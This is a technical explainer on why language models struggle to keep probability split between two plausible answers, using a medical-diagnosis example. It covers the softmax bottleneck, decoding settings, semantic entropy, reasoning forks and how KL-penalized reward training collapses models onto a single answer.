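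Researchers usually measure progress in language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise at the word that came next. Lower perplexity is better. On Penn Treebank, a standard test text, the mixture lowered the perplexity of a leading 2017 recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters. On a much larger news dataset, its perplexity was more than 5.6 points lower than the baseline's.

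Chang and McCallum later tried the mixture on GPT-2, a transformer, and found smaller gains. They argued that the K vectors could not vary independently because they all came from one hidden state. Their design, multi-facet softmax, also draws on hidden states from earlier positions and layers, and uses different vectors for different parts of the vocabulary. On web text, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.72 with its ordinary output layer, 18.63 with a mixture of three softmaxes and 18.29 with the multi-facet version. In the 10% of contexts where the multi-facet vectors pointed to clearly different words, the multi-facet version improved on the ordinary layer by about three times as much as it did elsewhere. This is consistent with the ordinary layer having trouble with splits in particular.

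They tested the parallelogram more directly with sentences built around two words from a set of four. In one example, the speaker has visited Paris and Germany and prefers one of them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete these sentences, kept the token vectors fixed, and tested it on pairs that had not appeared in training. A mixture of softmaxes cut perplexity on the validation set from 2.30 to 1.75 for words at opposite corners, and from 2.11 to 1.87 for neighboring corners. The theory predicts this larger gain for opposite corners. Among opposite corners, the mixture helped least with the family words, which include "king" and "woman", cutting perplexity from 2.95 to 2.82.

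The Paris example also lets us estimate h · ε. "Paris" and "Germany" are at opposite corners, with "France" and "Berlin" at the other two. The ordinary layer gave 89.3% to "Paris", 4.5% to "France" and 3.3% to "Germany", which leaves at most 2.9% for "Berlin". The product of the probabilities for "Paris" and "Germany" is therefore at least 22 times the product for the other two, so h · ε is at least 3.1. With that value, the parallelogram would allow about 41% each for "Paris" and "Germany". The parallelogram therefore can't be the whole reason "Germany" got only 3.3%, and part of the failure must lie in what the network learned to put into its hidden state. Chang and McCallum note that the right split may be possible in theory because of ε, but that models may still not learn to produce it. The multi-facet version gave 54.4% to "Paris" and 38.9% to "Germany", so extra vectors can make a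 split easier to learn even where a single vector could have expressed it.

Multi-facet softmax showed little clear benefit in complete answers. ProtoQA is a set of questions, such as what people do before they leave for work, that have several common answers. Multi-facet softmax raised the score for GPT-2's ten most frequent answers from 45.0% to 45.4%, which is within the margin of error.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a remedy that takes less computation. It uses one vector for words that already occur in the prompt and another for the rest of the vocabulary. The jester's sentence mentions "king" and "woman" but not "queen" or "man", so the two pairs no longer share a vector, and the equation between them no longer holds. With this change, the smallest GPT-2 reached a lower perplexity than with a mixture of softmaxes and ran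 faster. But none of these designs has become standard. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) still describes a single linear map followed by a softmax as the output layer that modern architectures share.

### How much room two answers need

The parallelogram shows that some arrangements of token vectors block some splits. But a network learns its token vectors, so it also matters how large the hidden state must be for a good arrangement to exist. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that, with suitable token vectors, a hidden state with 2k numbers is enough to split the probability evenly among any k tokens, with as little as desired on the others. A smaller one is not enough if the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens. For two answers, four numbers are enough, while GPT-2's smallest version has 768 and current models have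 thousands.

Their construction is simple enough to work through. Number the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give token t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To split evenly between tokens 2 and 5, the network outputs the hidden state (140, −69, 14, −1). The logit of token t is then

140t − 69t² + 14t³ − t⁴ = 100 − (t − 2)²(t − 5)²

The logit equals 100 for tokens 2 and 5, and is lower for every other token because the squares are positive. Tokens 3 and 4 come closest, with logits of 96. After the softmax, tokens 2 and 5 each have a probability of 49.1%, and all the others share 1.8%, no matter how many tokens there are. Doubling the hidden state raises the probabilities of tokens 2 and 5 to 49.98% each. The same method works for any other pair, with different numbers in the hidden state.

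This proves that a suitable arrangement exists, but trained models don't place their tokens along such a curve. The arrangement is also fragile, because neighboring tokens have similar vectors and a small error in the hidden state can move probability to the wrong one. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also prove that token vectors drawn at random can tolerate small errors in the hidden state, with a required dimension that grows in proportion to k log(V/k), where V is the number of tokens. For two tokens out of 50,000, the exact expression comes to about 22, times an unspecified constant. The tolerable error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k.

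Random vectors are a more realistic comparison than a curve, but training pulls the vectors of related words together, which is how the parallelograms arise. So the theorems rule out a shortage of dimensions as a general reason for a model failing to split probability between two answers, though it may still have trouble with a particular pair.

### Why splits are harder to learn

Zucchet and colleagues call the wider problem a curse of ambiguity, meaning that the more evenly probability is spread across possible next tokens, the harder the distribution is for a network to learn. They attribute this difficulty to storage, training time and noise, as well as dimension.

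The output layer can store only a limited number of contexts because they all share the same token vectors. When it links many contexts, each with a random hidden state, to k tokens apiece, every link interferes slightly with the others, so contexts with more tokens cause more interference. Zucchet and colleagues show that the number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to dV/k, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the size of the hidden state and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. By this formula, an even split between two tokens uses as much capacity as two certain predictions. They tested the formula by training small output layers with d and V both set to 128. These could store 1,028 contexts with four valid tokens each, but only 385 with sixteen, a slightly smaller decline than the formula predicts.

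Splits also take longer to learn. In a simplified model of a single context with k equally likely valid tokens, the error early in training falls at a rate proportional to 1/k, because each token appears less often as k grows. Late in training, the error is about k/t after time t, so an even two-way split has about twice the error of a single valid token at the same point.

Noise comes from the way language models see their training data. A text that could continue with either of two words continues with only one of them each time it appears, and each appearance pushes the model toward that word. The pushes cancel on average but never stop. Zucchet and colleagues calculate that they leave a permanent average error of

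η(k − 1) / (4k)

where η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. The main text of their paper sets η to 1, which hides the fact that the error is proportional to it. For two tokens the error is η/8, and for a single certain token it is zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, in their simplified model, an even split would typically drift to about 52.5/47.5 in one direction or the other. This is a small disturbance, and it favors neither answer in the long run. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training reduces it further.

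Zucchet and colleagues tested how these difficulties affect a real network, using text with known probabilities. To make this text, they counted how often each word follows each pair of words in a collection of simple stories, then generated new text from those counts. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of it. Among pairs of words that were equally common in training, the network's predictions were worse when more words could plausibly follow. A larger hidden state helped mainly with these ambiguous pairs, as the theory predicts. Training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words also helped mainly with these pairs.

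The network systematically gave probability to words that never follow the pair, so its predictions were more spread out than the true distribution. With an even split between two diagnoses, the same error might leave 47% for each and scatter 6% over wrong answers. A reader who asked repeatedly would still see the two diagnoses equally often. Mode collapse is the opposite error, in which one valid answer takes probability from the others.

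Less is known about full-sized language models, because nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text. Zucchet and colleagues used the OLMo-2 13B base model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far the OLMo-2 1B base model departed from it. Among contexts with similar estimated frequencies, the gap was larger where the 13B model spread its probability more widely. The exceptions were among rare contexts, where the two models often agreed because both were copying from earlier in the text. The experiment shows that ambiguous contexts are harder for the small model, but it measures only the overall size of the gap, so the small model's error could be leakage, concentration or both. The comparison also can't detect any errors the two models share.

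### How much the limit matters in practice

Chang and McCallum report a 2021 finding by Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen that rank was not enough to explain the gains from a mixture of softmaxes. This suggests that rank is not the main obstacle for language models. The Paris example suggests one reason rank doesn't fully explain the gains, since extra vectors also helped where a single vector could have done better than it did.

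The bottleneck might also prevent some words from ever ranking first, whatever the hidden state. A word's vector could lie in the middle of the others, so that some other word always has a higher logit. Godey and Artzi cite 2022 work by Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, who looked for such unreachable predictions in real language models and found them to be rare. Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden state with two numbers is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any desired precision, in every context. They add that Basri and Jacobs extended this in 2026 to more than the top token, in a paper whose title includes the claim that the bottleneck "does not limit the probabilities of the most likely tokens". Ambivalence concerns only the most likely tokens, so this result bears on it most directly. Like the four-number construction, though, it concerns what some choice of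 vectors can express, and a trained model has only the vectors it learned.

Researchers do not fully agree. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial obstacle in practice, and Chang, Yao and colleagues reached a similar view after trying the jester's sentence on GPT-3.5. The model gave "queen" only a small probability but gave "woman" about 67%, when an even split would have been better. They took this as evidence that even a hidden state with 12,000 numbers does not fully solve the problem.

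This evidence is weak. A parallelogram forces probability onto "queen" and "man" when "king" and "woman" are about equally likely, but "queen" received little. Chang, Yao and colleagues also found that the most likely word could change when the prompt listed its options in a different order. Reordering the options doesn't change the token vectors, so the difference must come from the hidden state. GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, which can favor one answer for reasons unrelated to the output layer. And if most of the remaining 33% went to "king", the model was still ambivalent, though it gave the two answers the wrong probabilities.

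Researchers also disagree about how much the output layer slows training. A network learns by passing an error signal backward from the logits through the hidden state, and Godey and Artzi measured that 95–99% of the signal's magnitude is lost at this step. They trained eight 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the rank of the output layer, and the model with rank 4,096 matched the final result of the one with rank 32 in a sixteenth of the training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that a low-rank layer also changes the model's predictions. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the whole layer raised it by 0.180. Murugan adds that the part of the signal that doesn't pass through the hidden state still trains the token vectors.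 Godey and Artzi's other main evidence was that a transformer failed to learn to repeat a single symbol when the vocabulary was large, but by Murugan's count the transformer saw only about five independent examples per symbol. Murugan's control is the cleaner test, but the model was roughly a thousand times smaller, so the size of the effect in large models remains open. The dispute is about how efficiently a network learns, and neither side claims that the backward signal makes a particular split of probability between answers impossible.

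### Which splits the layer can block

The geometry behind Zucchet and colleagues' proof gives an exact test for whether a model can split nearly all its probability between two given tokens. The test is whether the line between their vectors is an edge of the smallest convex solid containing all the token vectors. If it is, there is a direction in which those two vectors extend equally far and farther than all the others. A hidden state in that direction gives the two tokens equal logits, above all the rest, and making it longer reduces the probability of the rest toward zero. A small adjustment to the hidden state along the line between the two tokens changes the balance, so 70/30 is as achievable as 50/50.

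The layer can't split probability evenly between two tokens alone when the line between their vectors passes through the solid instead of along its edge. Some weighted average of the two vectors then equals a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, and those tokens must receive some of the probability. This happens if "king" and "woman" have the same midpoint as "queen" and "man", or if "maybe" lies exactly halfway between "yes" and "no". Exact coincidences are unlikely among learned vectors with thousands of entries. Near-coincidences are more common, and they matter because real hidden states have limited length, which limits how much probability the layer can take away from the words in between. The problem is therefore most likely for related words with other related words between them. For the abdominal patient, an example would be a vocabulary in which "appendicitis" and "kidney"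 had nearly the same midpoint as "appendix" and "nephritis", an inflammation of the kidney. A model that favored the first two equally would then give some probability to the other two as well.

A model that cannot split its probability between two particular tokens may still be able to split it between two answers, because the limit applies to one token at a time and most answers can begin in several ways. The jester's sentence could continue with "former" or "latter", whose vectors may have no interfering vectors between them. A model could divide its probability between "The appendix is inflamed" and "A kidney stone is likely" at the words "The" and "A", then give nearly all of it to a single word at each later step. The output layer would prevent the split only if it blocked every such pair of openings. When a model with thousands of dimensions gives 97% to appendicitis on evidence that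 fits both diagnoses, the cause is more likely to be its training and the hidden state it computed than the output layer.

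## How a split in probabilities turns into one written answer

A language model picks one token at a time, but it can still represent a 60/40 split between two complete answers exactly. Suppose a model replies either "The patient has appendicitis" or "The patient has a kidney stone", with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

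P(x_1, …, x_T) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · … · P(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

Both replies start with "The patient has", so each of those words has a probability of 1. The next word is "appendicitis" with probability 0.6 or "a" with probability 0.4. After "a", the words "kidney" and "stone" are certain. Multiplying the word probabilities gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for the first reply and 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4 for the second. All the uncertainty is at the fourth word, and whichever word the program draws there becomes part of the text that the model continues.

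The same method works for longer answers with many possible wordings. Let A(x) be the probability that a reply in favor of appendicitis begins with the text x, and let B(x) be the same for a kidney stone. After x, the weight on appendicitis should be

w(x) = 0.6 · A(x) / (0.6 · A(x) + 0.4 · B(x))

and the next-token distribution should be the average of the two answers' next-token distributions, with weights w(x) and 1 − w(x). This is Bayes' rule, with the model's own words as the evidence. "The patient has" is equally likely under both answers, so w stays at 0.6. "The patient has appendicitis" is impossible under the second answer, so w becomes 1 and the kidney stone no longer affects the text. A network that got these weights right at every token would produce the 60/40 mixture exactly, and no reply would fall between the two diagnoses.

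Each reply therefore names one answer even though the distribution is split, so a single reply is weak evidence about the split. A model with a 60/40 split names appendicitis 60% of the time and a nearly certain model does so 99% of the time, so one such reply favors near-certainty by only 1.65 to 1. Ten such replies out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since the split model would produce them with probability 0.6% and the nearly certain model with probability 90%. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the main city of France. The model usually names only Paris, although it also gives some probability to Toulouse and Marseille.

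### How decoding settings change the split

Dividing the logits by a temperature τ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/τ. In a 60/40 split favoring appendicitis, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 2.25 to 1, or about 69/31, and a temperature of 0.2 raises them to about 7.6 to 1, or 88/12. Greedy decoding, the limit as temperature approaches zero, always takes the most likely token, so every reply names appendicitis.

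Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the default settings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9. These settings turn a 60/40 split into 66/34, but an 80/20 split into 100/0. In the second case, the lower temperature raises the leading token to 91%, which exceeds the threshold, so the cutoff removes the other token. Repeated sampling would then never produce the answer to which the model gives 20%.

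### Answers with several wordings

An answer can have many wordings, which compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If a multiple-choice test lists only one of them as the correct option, the other takes some of its probability, and a wrong option can score higher. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this cannot happen if the unlisted wordings have less total probability than the gap between the top two options.

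Suppose a model gives a kidney stone 40% probability, all on one wording, and appendicitis 60%, split evenly over four wordings. The most likely single reply names a kidney stone, although appendicitis is the more likely answer. Whether greedy decoding makes this mistake depends on where the wordings diverge. If the four appendicitis wordings begin with different tokens, each of those tokens has only 15%, so greedy decoding picks the kidney stone. If all four begin with "Appendicitis", that opening has 60%, and greedy decoding picks appendicitis.

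Sharpening each token differs from sharpening whole answers, partly because one answer can have several wordings. Temperature rescales the probabilities at every token. The power distribution instead raises the probability of each complete reply to a power α above 1 and rescales once, over all possible replies. With one wording per diagnosis, α = 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. But if appendicitis has four wordings with probability 0.15 each, and kidney stone has one with probability 0.4, α = 2 gives them weights of 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 and 0.4² = 0.16. Kidney stone then leads by 64% to 36%, even if the four wordings of appendicitis share a first token.

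| Setting | One wording each | Four wordings of appendicitis, same first token | Four wordings of appendicitis, different first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69/31 | 69/31 | 36/64 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88/12 | 88/12 | 3/97 |
| Greedy decoding | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0/100 |
| Whole replies, α = 2 | 69/31 | 36/64 | 36/64 |

(The first number in each pair is for appendicitis.)

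Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that temperature sampling and sampling from the power distribution differ in general. Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the sum to a power. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to that power before adding, so it favors a token with one likely continuation over a token with many unlikely ones.

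This can help in mathematics, where the wrong answers may together be more likely than the right one even though each is less likely on its own. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong ones have 10% each, setting α = 4 raises the right answer's probability to 92%. On 250 competition problems, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one ordinary reply and 79.2% with a sampler that approximated the power distribution by comparing sixteen candidates.

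When both answers deserve attention, the same operation makes the second less likely to appear, since α = 4 turns a 60/40 split into 84/16. Practical samplers may make it rarer still. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In one run with 64 parallel candidates, the final replies had only six distinct beginnings. They conclude that these samplers mainly search for high-probability text, so an answer could disappear even when the formula gives it a 16% probability.

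### Grouping replies by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which adds up the wordings of each answer and so recovers the 60/40 split. They first sample several replies to the same question. A smaller language model then checks each pair for mutual entailment, meaning that each reply, read together with the question, implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass this test as answers to a question about the capital of France, so they go into the same group. Finally, Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities in each group c and take the entropy of the totals:

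p(c) = Σ_{s in c} p(s)

SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

If a model gives appendicitis a 60% probability, split evenly among four wordings, and a kidney stone 40% in a single wording, the entropy over individual replies is 2.17 bits. The semantic entropy, which groups replies by meaning, is 0.97 bits, the same as for any other 60/40 split. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can use each group's share of the replies instead.

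Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT-30B, a 2022 model, with ten replies per question. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one, which would happen half the time by chance. The rate was 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the groups instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. Semantic entropy predicted errors best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, but that temperature turns a 60/40 split into 69/31, so the best setting for predicting errors gives a distorted measure of the split.

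Some newer methods predict errors better than semantic entropy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's text, on two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. On open-ended questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.761 and came tenth among the 11 methods that compare sampled replies, though the best of the 11 averaged only 0.783. A method that asks the model to state probabilities for several answers, and averages them over samples, reached 0.825.

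These scores are weak evidence about how well semantic entropy detects ambivalence. *Position* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the uncertainty a model ought to express, so researchers use correctness as a stand-in. A method could measure the answer distribution perfectly and still score badly because the model was confidently wrong. Wang and Zhang also drew only five replies per question. With a 60/40 split, all five replies agree 9% of the time, and the less likely answer is in the majority 32% of the time.

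The grouping step can also split one answer into two, which makes a model that is certain look ambivalent. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct answers about the traits of mammals that fail the entailment test because one of them adds "like humans and dogs". *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with distances between vectors that represent the replies. But two replies that disagree only about a name or a date can have similar vectors, so this method can miss a real disagreement. Wang and Zhang found that the most successful sampling methods kept entailment but scored how strongly replies support or contradict each other instead of sorting them into fixed groups.

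### When reasoning settles the answer early

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the choice often happens in the reasoning. The probability of an answer a is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning r that the model might write:

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) · P(a | r)

Suppose a model is choosing between appendicitis and a kidney stone. It begins by discussing the appendix in 60% of its replies and the urinary tract in the other 40%. After the first kind of reasoning it gives appendicitis a probability of 98%, and after the second, 3%. Across all replies, the probability of appendicitis is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 60%. But when the model names its diagnosis in any one reply, the probability is either 98% for appendicitis or 97% for a kidney stone. The answer distribution has 0.97 bits of entropy, but on average only 0.16 bits remain at that point.

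Researchers can recover the split by resampling from earlier points in the reply. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took a greedy reply from GPT-3.5 and, at each position, tried every token with a probability of at least 5%. They had the model complete the reply 30 times from each of these tokens. The researchers then weighted the final answers by the token probabilities to get an answer distribution for every position.

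For one question about an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34. There the reply continued with "Mia", and from then on nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. The greedy reply also differed from the answer the model would have given most often, which can happen because greedy decoding picks the most likely next token rather than the most likely complete answer.

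Bigelow and colleagues ran this analysis on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, in 27% to 43% of questions on mathematics and general knowledge, and in none of the questions about tracking a coin. Some changes came at tokens that seem unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis.

With thirty completions, an estimate of a 60/40 split is typically off by about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, using 200 completions per token choice on 100 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 on two questions. With more completions, most of the small fluctuations disappeared. The answer distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, separated by a few sharp forks.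 The remaining noise shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of completions, as it would if it came only from sampling. So some of the instability in the earlier results was probably chance, but the forks were real. The evidence covers only small models and fairly short reasoning.

Resampling at every token took roughly a million tokens per question in the GPT-3.5 study. Looking for tokens where the model's probabilities are spread out uses less compute, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that the alternatives at such tokens often mean the same thing, like "company" and "company's". Completing the text from each alternative shows whether the choice affects the answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses a model's confidence to choose where to branch its reasoning on competition mathematics. On one set of problems, 83% of the chosen branching points came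 inside or right after a key step, such as the middle of an equation.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues suggest that language models decide what to say as they go, whereas people usually plan to some extent before they speak. If so, a model at the start of its reasoning might have a 60/40 answer distribution only because of how its later choices are likely to turn out, with neither diagnosis represented in its hidden state. Resampling cannot distinguish such a model from one that represents both diagnoses from the start, so researchers need to combine it with probes and interventions on hidden states.

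### How a blend differs from a mixture

In a mixture, each reply supports one diagnosis throughout. A blend appears when the model fails to update the weights it gives the two diagnoses after writing one of them. Suppose each reply names appendicitis or a kidney stone, and then a treatment, either removing the appendix or waiting for the stone to pass. If the model chooses the diagnosis with 60/40 weights and keeps those weights for the treatment, 24% of its replies will pair appendicitis with waiting for a stone to pass, and another 24% will pair a kidney stone with removing the appendix. An exact mixture also averages the two next-token distributions, but it updates the weights to reflect the text already written.

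A capable model should rarely make such a crude error, but small lapses add up over a long reply. If each of 20 statements after the diagnosis has an independent 1% chance of fitting the other diagnosis instead, about 18% of replies will contain at least one such statement.

To distinguish a blend from a mixture, a researcher has to compare the parts of each reply. In the treatment example, with either one, 60% of replies name appendicitis and 60% recommend removing the appendix. The diagnosis and the treatment always occur together in the mixture but occur independently in the blend. A researcher who records only the diagnosis would miss the difference.

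A blend can also be a single word, such as "maybe" in place of "yes" or "no", or a vague phrase that fits both diagnoses, such as "a problem in the lower abdomen". Goloburda and colleagues found that models can answer ambiguous questions with generic replies that fit several readings, and that measures based on token probabilities then show low uncertainty because such replies are likely.

A reply can also state the split. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a model that says it is 75% sure the answer is Paris but that it could also be Toulouse or Marseille. If the model gave this reply every time, all its replies would mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy would be zero even though each reply described a split. Semantic entropy can therefore detect ambivalence only when individual replies commit to different answers.

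## Why reward training favours a single answer

Consider a group of patients whose descriptions look alike to a model. Of these patients, 60% have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone. During training, the model names one diagnosis for each patient and earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it names appendicitis for a share q of them, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

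A model that answers in proportion to its beliefs has q = 0.6 and scores 0.52, while one that always names appendicitis scores 0.60. The average score rises linearly with q, so the best choice is q = 1, even if the patients were split 51/49.

Always naming the more likely diagnosis is sensible if the model may name only one and both errors are equally bad. But anyone who samples replies to find out how sure the model is will then miss its 60/40 split between the two diagnoses. A reward for well-calibrated probabilities would favour reporting that split, but a reward for correct answers alone does not.

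### The effect of a penalty for change

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all possible replies y, and π and π_ref are their probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

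Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

We can find the best distribution by rearranging this expression. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the whole objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. So π* is the optimum, and for two answers Z cancels:

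π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

For the patients above, the two diagnoses receive average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reference model is split 60/40 between them, the optimal split is 65/35 at β = 1 and 92/8 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the odds are about 700 million to one in favour of the first diagnosis.

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes have no penalty at all. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common value. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by e^100, which is more than 10^43.

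The formula describes the result that training aims for, but a real model may stop short of it or end up with a different one. Computing the penalty exactly would require a sum over every possible reply, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that some ways of doing this do not optimize the intended objective, including the one popularized by GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each reply with others to the same question. Another has an average gradient of zero, so on average it does not pull the model back toward the reference.

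### When raters disagree

In preference training, developers usually fit the reward to raters' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted reward gap r_A − r_B is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.5^(1/β). A small β therefore exaggerates the raters' majority, just as a low temperature exaggerates the leading token.

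| β | Reference 50/50 | Reference 80/20 | Reference 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 86/14 | 27/73 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 90/10 | 36/64 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 99.6/0.4 | 94/6 |
| 0.01 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

(The first number in each pair is for A, which 60% of raters prefer.)

Only one cell reproduces the raters' 60/40 division, the one with β = 1 and an evenly split reference model. With the same reference model, β = 0.1 produces a 98/2 split. When the reference model favors B by 80/20 and β = 1, the raters' majority answer gets only 27%.

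In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores the minority's preference. Without a penalty, they point out, a 51/49 split among raters is enough to cause it. This would happen even if the reward model captured the raters' preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not prevent it. Disagreement is common. In two earlier projects they cite, trained raters disagreed with each other or with the researchers in 23% to 37% of comparisons.

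Reward training with a KL penalty can still collapse onto one answer, because the other answers can keep probabilities that are positive but too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that its model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof is correct, since π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is never zero when π_ref(y) is positive. But in the table, an evenly split reference model and β = 0.01 leave B with a probability of about 1 in 400,000,000,000,000,000.

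Even at β = 0.1, where B keeps 1.7% of the probability, there is an 84% chance that ten replies in a row would all give A, and a nucleus cutoff of 0.9 would remove B if the two answers differed in a single token. A softmax gives every token a positive probability with or without a penalty, so a nonzero probability for B doesn't distinguish an ambivalent model from a collapsed one. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the best-rewarded options as the penalty weakens.

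Xiao and colleagues instead use preference matching, which replaces the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each reply so that the optimum matches the raters' preferences. The average bonus equals the entropy of the model's distribution. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so a reward gap of ln 1.5 between two replies gives a 60/40 split, whatever the reference model favored. They prove that any other bonus with this property differs only by terms that don't affect the optimum.

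The pure form of the method produced text that barely resembled language, because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless and the reference model no longer kept their probabilities low. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to replies that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

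After standard training, the KL divergence between the model's preference and the reward model's, measured on two generated replies to each prompt, was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. The modified method lowered these to 1.57 and 0.68. A divergence of 1.57 is still about as large as the gap between a model that favors one reply 99 to 1 and raters who favor the other 80 to 20. The modified Llama model also wrote replies more than twice as long.

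Matching the split in raters' preferences is appropriate only for some questions. Xiao and colleagues want it where there is no single correct answer and the reply depends on opinion. If 60% of raters preferred a reply that diagnosed appendicitis, that would not make appendicitis 60% likely.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

A lopsided reference model can become more lopsided even if raters judge both answers equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. They write the reward as

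r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the reply and α is the strength of the bias. The log probability under the reference model measures how typical the text is. Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When two replies are equally good, their relative probability depends only on the first factor. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent γ is 5, which turns a 60/40 split in the reference model into 88/12, the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2.

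As in power sampling, the exponent applies to whole replies, so a less likely answer with one typical wording can become more probable than a more likely answer whose probability is split among several wordings.

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. When a reply's relative typicality increased by one standard deviation, the odds that raters would prefer it rose by 42% to 47%.

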